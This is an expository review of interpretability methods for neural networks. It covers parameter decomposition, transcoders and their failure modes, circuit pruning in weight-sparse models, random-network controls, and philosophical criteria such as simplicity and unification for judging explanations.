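They trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error, and compared the description lengths. The least sparse autoencoders learned tiny fragments of digits, and the sparsest learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The one with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging, but the autoencoders described the images themselves, so it isn't evidence about how a network processes them.

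Even an ideal description of a network's activations leaves out how the network computes them. Later work also sought short descriptions, but of other aspects of the network. Sharkey helped develop a method for parameters, and Ayonrinde contributed to a proposal about computation.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as a single vector and looks for vectors of the same dimension but smaller magnitude, called parameter components, that add up to it. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might be stored across many neurons in several layers, but a single component could still contain all the weights involved. Changing the weights along that component should then affect the output only on inputs for which the network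 needs that fact.

Braun and colleagues want the components to be faithful, minimal and simple. The components are faithful if they add up to the original weights, and minimal if the network needs as few of them as possible on each input. They are simple if each involves as little machinery as possible, which the team measures by rank. A weight matrix of rank one reads activations along a single direction and writes along a single direction, and a matrix of rank five is a sum of five such matrices. Ideally, the method would minimise the total rank of the components in use,

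Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l),

where P_c,l is the part of component c in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on input x and 0 otherwise.

Rank changes in jumps, which makes it hard to reduce by gradual training, so APD uses a smoother substitute. Training repeats these steps:

1. Add up all the components and penalise any difference from the original weights.
2. Run the network and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. An exact answer would need a separate run for every combination of ablated components.
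3. Keep only the components with the highest estimates, run the network with their sum as its weights, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise the active components for their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.

In some experiments the team also penalised differences in internal activations, because the components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

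They tested APD on three small networks. In one, five features pass through a hidden layer with two dimensions, so the network must store them in overlapping directions. The expected mechanism for each feature is the column of the weight matrix that stores it. APD's components pointed in almost the same directions as these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 out of 1, but were about 11 per cent too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could have found at most two components. In a larger version, with forty features and ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6 per cent too small.

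Another network used 50 neurons to approximate x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Ablating half of the components made little difference when the team kept the ones needed for the active inputs, but greatly increased the error when it didn't keep them. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often in the third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

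These tests provide less independent support than they seem to. Braun and colleagues argue that the columns are the mechanisms of the first network because they add up to the weight matrix, few are needed at once, and each has rank one. APD optimises for those same properties, so the test shows that training can find the decomposition that best meets these criteria, but not that this decomposition is the right one. The other two networks are better tests because the 100 functions come from the training task, but a network could learn a task without having a separate part for each function.

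### Random and adversarial ablations

A decomposition can reproduce every training output without giving any information about the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical decomposition with a separate component for each training input, chosen to give the right output by itself. One more component, which is never active, makes the total equal the network's weights. Only one component is active on each input, but the decomposition is a look-up table, and someone could build its active components without looking inside the network.

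Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which several of the same researchers introduced in 2025, rules this out with random ablations. It works with subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, because storing many full-sized weight vectors would take too much memory. An auxiliary network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

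m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same. The look-up table fails this test because entries for other inputs are partly switched on and distort the output.

Random ablation also reveals components that cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components together could miss them. But removing only one changes the output by 5, so both have to count as important.

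Random combinations may still miss the worst ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without further safeguards, they could find values of r that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that make the reconstruction least accurate, and trains the subcomponents to keep it accurate at those values.

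VPD has four requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be important on any input. Any set that includes the important components must reproduce the output, which is how the team defines mechanistic faithfulness. Each component should also be simple, which the method encourages through the rank-one limit and a penalty. The penalty for one subcomponent needed half the time is larger than the total for two that are each needed a quarter of the time, which favors separating unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. The team justifies the penalty partly by description length, arguing that frequently used subcomponents have to be stated more precisely because an error in their weights matters every time the network uses them.

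### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting all 24 of its attention and MLP weight matrices into subcomponents. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text.

Some of the resulting parts span several attention heads. In the second layer, two subcomponents, one from each of the two matrices that determine attention scores, accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction removed that attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. An explanation in terms of heads would have to describe the same behaviour several times.

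The important subcomponents reproduce the model only roughly. The original model has a loss of 2.71 in predicting the next token. With only these subcomponents, the loss is 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Randomly ablating the other subcomponents instead gave a loss of 2.84.

Adversarial ablations did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a lot.

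Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but think complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add a small amount of noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, but removing only the negative half would raise the output by 0.5. They would still like to describe these circuits as unused. To stop the search from exploiting cases like this, they use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations researchers are likely to make.

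They also edited one subcomponent by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a favourable case. The experiment shows that the subcomponent has some control over the behaviour, but not that it is the right unit of explanation.

### Comparisons with transcoders and between runs

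When all four MLP layers were replaced at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with their usual training did at the same level of sparsity, on three different ways of counting active parts. The comparison was not entirely fair, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders' usual training matches each layer's activations.

When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the best of them did better than VPD as long as they received activations from the original model, as they had in training. One with 16 active features per layer increased the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. When the transcoders received activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements, they increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD increased it by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the conditions tested. Whether a replacement with few active parts has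 a low error can therefore depend heavily on how it is run.

VPD also seems to avoid unlimited dictionary growth, even without a penalty on dictionary size. The team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counted slightly differently from before). Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all the features they were given.

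Different runs of VPD did not find the same subcomponents, however. The team decomposed the model with five random seeds and matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another. The average cosine similarities were:

| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write to | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
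| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |

Whole subcomponents score lower partly because their similarity is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so two similarities of 0.5 give a score of 0.25. They scored only 0.01 before training, so the trained runs do have something in common, but transcoders trained in the usual way are much more consistent.

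Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They think many decompositions may be equally good and mechanistically faithful, and they value faithfulness more than consistency. Consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method can make the same mistake on every run. But low consistency might also mean that training stops before it finds the best decomposition. Comparing the description lengths and robustness of the decompositions from different runs would help to distinguish these possibilities. Two different decompositions would be genuine rivals if they did equally well, but not if one did clearly better.

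### From parameters to computation

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the forward pass, all the steps from input to output. They say they lack a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

Non-linear steps are the main difficulty. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one subcomponent and −2 from another. Together they give an output of 1, but separately they would give 3 and 0, so adding the separate outputs doesn't give the joint output. If many subcomponents interact like this, the description of their interactions could be far longer than the list of their weights. The team's early measurements suggest that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but the team doesn't consider this strong evidence.

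The circuits in the paper also leave out part of the computation. The team draws attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input. The graphs don't give the function that relates the two, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. In the currency example, a graph could show that the euro amount strongly affected the price in dollars, but not that the layer multiplied the amount by a rate.

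*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for describing the computation itself using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. The framework separates a model's syntax (a diagram of its components and their connections) from its semantics (the function each component carries out). An interpretation explains each component in terms that people understand. The explanation based on a component's place in the diagram has to agree with the explanation based on what it does.

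This agreement is too easy to achieve if explanations can be vague, since "a mathematical function" is true of every component. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require compositional faithfulness: from the explanation alone, it must be possible to reconstruct each component's function to within a chosen tolerance ε. If f is a component, I(f) its explanation, R the reconstruction and d a measure of distance between functions, the condition is

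d(f, R(I(f))) ≤ ε.

Someone who understands the parts in this way can combine them to work out what the whole model does.

Their measure of quality starts from the two-part code, and they call the length of the explanation its complexity. They fix the tolerance and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than minimising the sum of the code's two parts. They argue that this suits neural networks because we can know a network exactly, unlike noisy data.

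Complexity is harder to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues use an upper limit on it instead, calculated from the model's diagram and functions. They look for a compressive refinement, which rewrites the model in simpler parts without changing its function. For instance, a model that recognises an animal and its colour might mix the two tasks throughout its layers, and a refinement could separate them. In the currency example, a refinement might separate the multiplication from the list of rates.

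A shorter diagram may no longer describe how the original network works. Gauderis and colleagues treat input–output behaviour as fixed and the division into components as something to improve. If a rewrite only had to preserve outputs, we could turn a network that runs bubble sort into one that runs insertion sort, and then explain every part of the new network perfectly. Checking only the parts of the new network would not reveal this change. They allow the distance d to cover interventions as well as ordinary inputs, which would help if the interventions were made on the original network.

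### Defining mechanisms by description length

Braun and colleagues say it is reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour, averaged over the training data. This is a claim about what mechanisms are. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same people, are more cautious. They say that components meeting their requirements would be strong candidates for the true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that we would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

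The 2025 definition leaves little room for that doubt. Description lengths are whole numbers of bits in any practical code, so at least one decomposition must be the shortest. Even a network with random weights would have mechanisms, although there might be only one, the whole network. To doubt that mechanisms exist, we need a stricter definition, such as one that requires the network to use different parts on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this kind of modularity, and say that a network couldn't be divided into separate functional units without it.

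The toy experiments also fit poorly with the definition. Braun and colleagues describe the columns of the weight matrix as candidates for the ground truth and judge APD by whether it recovers them. This makes more sense on the evidential reading, since it assumes that we can sometimes identify a mechanism in another way. If the shortest decomposition were the mechanism by definition, comparing APD's result with the mechanism could only reveal mistakes in the training or the approximations. If the true minimum differed from the columns, we would have to conclude that the columns were not the mechanisms.

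A defender of the definition could accept that several decompositions are equally short and, like Lewis, count only what they share as the mechanism. For example, two runs of VPD might divide the same two-dimensional part of a weight matrix along different axes. The mechanism would then be the sum that both pairs of subcomponents share, not either pair itself. The low similarity between individual subcomponents does not rule out this kind of agreement.

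The choice of code is a more serious problem, because it affects how many mechanisms there are. To group subcomponents into larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

Σ_i s_i × (log₂ k + α × r_i),

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i is active and r_i is its total rank. The first term is the cost of naming the active groups across a whole dataset. The second is the cost of describing their weights for a single input, and α determines how much this matters.

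Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two rank-one subcomponents are equally common and occur together half the time. Merging them shortens the description if α is less than about 6.6. They would therefore be one mechanism at α = 1 and two at α = 20, even though the network is the same. The team did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable by themselves. That is reasonable if the groups are only a convenient summary. But if mechanisms are defined as the parts of the shortest description, we have to justify a value of α before we can say how many mechanisms the network has.

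## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

If researchers know how a network works before they try to explain it, they can check whether a short explanation describes its real steps. They build a network to follow certain steps, or choose one whose steps they already understand. Then they fit a sparse explanation to it, such as a transcoder, and compare that explanation with the known steps. Braun and colleagues ran this kind of test on toy networks, and their decomposition largely recovered the expected parts. Similar tests of transcoders have been less encouraging.

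### A transcoder that memorises a repeated input

Olah studied a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It does this with two ReLU neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

If x_i is 0.4, the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. If x_i is −0.4, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. Each number in the training inputs was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned neurons almost identical to the layer's.

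Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. The layer has no special treatment for p. Three of its neurons are active, one for each 1, and a transcoder with three matching features pays the sparsity penalty for all of them. It can pay less by using a single feature that is active only near p and writes p as its output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b).

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in x, which is 3 when x is p. If λ is 10 and b is 29, for example, the feature is active only when this sum is above 2.9, and its output at p is exactly p.

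When p made up 5 per cent of the training inputs, the transcoder learned a feature like this, and its features for the first three numbers stopped being active on p. Olah calls the new feature a datapoint feature. It would correctly describe a layer that had memorised p, but only the transcoder had memorised it. Datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether they formed.

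Minimising the description length of the activations would not necessarily prevent this error. Suppose we describe each output by listing its active features, at 16 bits per feature. The datapoint feature saves 32 bits each time p occurs. Even if it took 1,000 bits to state the new feature and the changes to the others, the savings would exceed this after 32 occurrences of p, or about 640 inputs. Adding the datapoint feature therefore shortens the description of this dataset, even though the rule "take the absolute value of each number" is enough to describe the layer.

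### Matching Jacobians

A datapoint feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.99, the layer's first three outputs become 0.99, 1 and 1, but with the values of λ and b above, the datapoint feature gives 0.9 for all three.

The Jacobian is a table of these responses, which records how fast each output changes with each input. In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the datapoint feature, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

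‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Calculating this directly would be very expensive in a large model, but comparing the effects of the two Jacobians on random vectors gives the same penalty on average.

The penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and notes that a transcoder might match the Jacobian spuriously, using features that have large weights but are barely active and so add little to some sparsity penalties.

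A perfect match to the Jacobian may not be desirable in a real model. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the others. A good explanation should leave out the small ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured this agreement for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the true Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of the model's own neurons. This is a reason to be suspicious of the transcoders, but some of the difference might be harmless.

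### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

A cross-layer transcoder has features that can write to several later layers, so it can also leave out a step between layers. A group of researchers demonstrated this with a network that they built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
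- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

When a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1. When a is −1 and b is 1, f is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with up to 32 features in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight features from the first layer and none from the second. The eight features together work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the expression is true, and write to both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detect that a pair matches and cancel the unwanted outputs.

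The original network doesn't work this way. Its second layer depends on the results of the first, and cutting the connection between them breaks the computation. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, kept both steps.

The researchers attribute the problem to how the penalty counts decoders, the vectors that a feature writes to each layer. If the penalty only counts active features, a feature that writes to ten layers adds the same amount to it as a feature that writes to one. Some penalties also depend on the size of the decoders, but treat all of a feature's decoders as one long vector. Four decoders of length 1 then have a combined length of √4, or 2, so writing to four layers adds only twice as much to the penalty as writing to one.

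### Few active features or a short description

The researchers did not measure the description length of the two circuits, so the figures below are a separate calculation. The transcoder's circuit is larger as a whole, with eight features in use compared with the network's five hidden neurons. It is also less sparse. Each of the network's neurons is active on a quarter of the inputs, so 1.25 neurons are active on average, while the transcoder had about two active features.

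A stronger sparsity penalty would not necessarily lead to the true circuit, however. A lookup table with a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one pair differs averages only 0.75 active features. The researchers suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. If the penalty is proportional to the size of each decoder, this raises the table's average penalty from 0.93 to 1.10, still below the true circuit's 1.25.

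We can compare full descriptions using a tidy version of the one-step circuit. It keeps e, f, g and h and adds four neurons such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input that makes the expression true. The added neurons take the original inputs and connect directly to i. The true circuit has 17 connections and the tidy one-step circuit has 32.

One possible code uses 5 bits for each connection and 5 bits per neuron for its constant and other details. Another gives the weight of every possible connection as −1, 0 or 1, using about 1.6 bits for each weight and one bit per neuron for its constant. We can also list the values of e through i for every input instead of describing the circuits.

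| | Listing the connections | Writing out every weight |
|---|---|---|
| True two-step circuit | 110 bits | 70 bits |
| One-step circuit | 200 bits | 122 bits |
| Table of values | 80 bits | 80 bits |

The true circuit is shorter than the one-step circuit in both codes, but it is shorter than the table only in the second. A cleverer one-step circuit has six neurons but still has 25 connections. It adds ReLU(a − b + c − d) and ReLU(a − b − c + d) to the first four neurons, then sets i to 2e + g + h minus half the sum of the two new values.

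The choice of code matters less in a larger network. With eight pairs of inputs instead of two, the two-step circuit needs 17 neurons, the tidy one-step circuit needs 272, and the lookup table has 65,536 rows, so any ordinary code would make the two-step circuit the shortest explanation. But the sparsest explanation would still be a lookup table with a feature for each combination of inputs, because it never has more than one active feature, while the true circuit has about four.

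The experiment is therefore good evidence against measuring simplicity by the number of active features, but not against measuring it by description length, which also counts the bits needed to specify the features.

### When two circuits agree on every input

Some readers of the cross-layer study asked whether the missing step matters if the outputs are right. One wanted to see the transcoder fail on inputs other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they made wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers agreed that this would be an interesting test, but replied that two different circuits can give the same outputs even on new inputs. For example, two models could multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The researchers thought a transcoder was supposed to show how the model solved the task.

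The tidy one-step circuit supports this reply. For all values of a, b, c and d between −1 and 1, including fractions, it gives exactly the same values of e to i as the original network. Small changes to the input within that range therefore have the same effect on both.

But an intervention can distinguish them. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. Overwriting e with 0 changes i to 0 in the original network but leaves it at 1 in the one-step circuit. Comparing Jacobians for the second layer alone would also reveal the difference, because i depends on e only in the original network. The missing step therefore matters to anyone who plans to edit e.

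*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that researchers get a partly independent check on a cross-layer transcoder by using it to choose an intervention, then making that intervention on the original model. If the transcoder is wrong about the computation, the predicted effect will often not appear.

### Signs of missing steps in language models

The cross-layer study also looked for missing steps in two language models. One test used both kinds of transcoder, trained on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained together on a combined loss, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. We would expect this pattern if the cross-layer transcoder moved later steps into early features.

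In Gemma 2, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the model's top prediction to features in the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread the contributions fairly evenly across layers. The two kinds of transcoder came from different developers, so other aspects of their training might explain part of this difference.

The per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for words about selling. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features,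 and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

The steering result shows that the verb features partly control the model's output, so leaving them out is probably a mistake. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2. The researchers acknowledge that the model might use a shallow lookup table here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be adding steps that don't exist.

### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

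Another approach is to make the network sparse, so that its circuits are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Weight sparsity restricts the whole network, not just the parts active on one input, so it is closer to a limit on description length. Specifying which L of a network's N weights are nonzero takes roughly L log₂ N bits.

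The team then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They pruned nodes by fixing their activations at an average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, which chooses between single and double quotation marks to close a string, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing only the nodes in a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task.

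Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model tells how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The team reasoned that a longer list would dilute this signal, and the full model did fail on longer lists. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the prediction was about the full model.

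A later replication, on a model trained on short stories, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But many of these circuits did not match the full model. A head that attended strongly to a person's name in the full model attended equally to every word in the pruned one. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned circuit.

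Pruning even produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

The pruned circuits also generalised differently. In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her" to match the first name. The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target accuracy on mixed pairs, but many of those circuits almost always failed on same-gender pairs.

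The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher who ran it later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful. The results are therefore a stronger argument against choosing circuits by size and accuracy alone than against training sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models could be interpreted individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

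*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how pruning can go wrong. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output is still correct if we set just one of the nodes to 0. The smallest circuits that fit the outputs therefore contain one node each, although the network uses both. Since A and B play identical roles, a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one circuit over the other.

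Interventions on single nodes distinguish the circuits. Setting A to 0 leaves the full network's output unchanged, because B still copies the input, but the circuit with only A would output 0. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the full network output 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results.

### Explanations of random networks

Networks with random weights provide another useful test, as Sutter and colleagues' experiments with alignment maps showed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

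A language model then described what each feature responded to, and the team measured how well these descriptions identified the words that activated the feature. Trained and random models often scored similarly, especially the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only when the team replaced each word's representation with fresh random noise.

However, features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network still carries out a basic computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, so the autoencoders may have described that computation correctly. The experiment shows that a good score is weak evidence of a learned mechanism, but it doesn't show that every explanation of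 a random network is false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs, turns this control into a statistical test. A researcher runs the same method on B randomised networks and counts how many, k, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

(1 + k) / (B + 1).

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a model's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance in every layer of BERT, an older language model. But their results were not statistically significant in any layer when compared with those from 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did beat the randomised versions, but only in the middle layers.

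### Recovering planted features and circuits

Sparse methods sometimes find the features that researchers have planted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that allowed exactly 20 active features on each input recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs with the same average sparsity recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the first design recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

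Those activations did not come from a network, but *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) used a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. The neurons are therefore a known set of parts, and most appear to have a clear meaning. The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of features and sparsity. The average cosine similarity between the vector a neuron writes and the closest learned vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Modelling the layer's computation therefore helped, but the match was still far from perfect, even with the correct settings.

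Other researchers plant whole circuits. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that translates human-readable programs into transformer weights. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used such programs to train more realistic networks. During training, they intervened on the parts assigned to the program and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. They also penalised it if intervening on other parts changed its output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the planted circuit often affected the output.

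They tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth, which relies on gradients. The networks are small and each runs only one algorithm, so success on them is not enough reason to trust a method on a language model. The result also supports testing connections by intervention more than it supports preferring small circuits.

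Even a planted circuit may not be the only one that works. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes 11 models with a hidden behaviour planted in a known set of features. Removing the whole set always removed the behaviour. Keeping only that set reproduced the behaviour in two models, because some features in the set suppressed the behaviour. But in all 11 models, a smaller selection from the set was enough to reproduce it, and other working circuits included features from outside the set.

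### A needlessly long procedure

Most planted mechanisms are reasonably efficient, so the true circuit is often among the shorter descriptions. A network deliberately built to be wasteful is a harder test for simplicity. Suppose such a network has eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first one. It XORs the first input with the second, then XORs the result with the third, and so on up to the eighth. It then XORs the result with the eighth input again, then the seventh, and so on back to the second. The repeated inputs cancel, leaving the first. In a three-input version with every input set to 1, for instance, the running value is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

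Each step can use two ReLU neurons like those in Olah's layer, because the absolute difference between two bits is their XOR. The eight-input network needs 14 steps.

The shortest account of the network's outputs is "copy the first input", which needs 3 bits to identify one of the eight inputs. A second account, which lists the starting input and the input used at each step, takes 45 bits. Both give the correct output for all 256 combinations of input values, so a preference for shorter descriptions would select the first. But the first account misdescribes the network's steps, which use each of the other seven inputs twice.

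The ranking changes if we also have to describe the running value after every step. The copying account predicts none of the 13 values before the output. Listing them for all 256 inputs takes 3,328 bits, so the longer procedure now gives a much shorter total description.

Recording these values is still not quite enough, because a rival account can match the true procedure on every value in every ordinary run. After the halfway point, the running value goes back through its earlier values in reverse order, so the network could instead be storing the first seven running values and playing them back. We can state this account about as briefly as the true procedure, if we shorten the true procedure to "then use the same inputs in reverse order".

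An intervention at the halfway point can distinguish the true procedure from the account in which the network plays back stored values. If all eight inputs are 0, the running value is always 0. If a researcher changes it to 1 after the eighth input, it stays at 1 through the remaining steps in the real network, so the output is 1. If the network were playing back stored values, the output would still be 0. Once the data include such interventions, the playback account needs extra bits to correct its predictions, and the true procedure becomes the shorter description.

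## Unification and the other virtues

Simplicity can favour the wrong account when the evidence is incomplete. For example, if researchers see only the outputs of the network that XORs its inputs twice, the shortest description that fits them leaves out every step the network takes. Scientists also value other qualities in a theory, and some of these might help researchers choose between explanations of a network.

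### Kuhn, Kitcher and Deutsch

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five criteria for a good theory in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977):

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- Scope: its consequences extend beyond the observations it was meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
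- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new connections between known ones.

Philip Kitcher argued in "Explanatory Unification" (1981) that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. A pattern is a template with instructions for filling its gaps. In Newton's mechanics, we list the forces on a body, put them into F = ma and solve for the motion, whether the body is an apple or a planet. The best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. An argument is an explanation because it follows a pattern in that set, so Kitcher's account is constitutive, like Lewis's account of laws.

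Kitcher also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that few arguments fit them. Otherwise "God wants this to happen, and whatever God wants happens" would unify everything. A lookup table offered as an explanation of a network has the same fault, because the argument "the table lists this output, and the network returns what the table lists" has the same form whatever the network computes.

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone visits Hades. We could replace any of these characters and still predict one winter a year. An explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because each detail helps to account for the seasons. It also correctly implies that the two hemispheres have winter at different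 times.

### Formulas for the virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these ideas with a Bayesian account of explanation and give formulas for most of the virtues, so that researchers can calculate them in the same way. If E is an explanation and x is a set of observations x₁, x₂ and so on, they divide the explanation's fit into two parts:

log P(x | E) = Σ log P(xᵢ | E) + log [P(x | E) / Π P(xᵢ | E)].

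The first part, descriptiveness, measures how well E predicts each observation separately. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better E predicts the observations together than separately. Unification is the average co-explanation over the data we would expect if E were true, so we can calculate it before making any observations.

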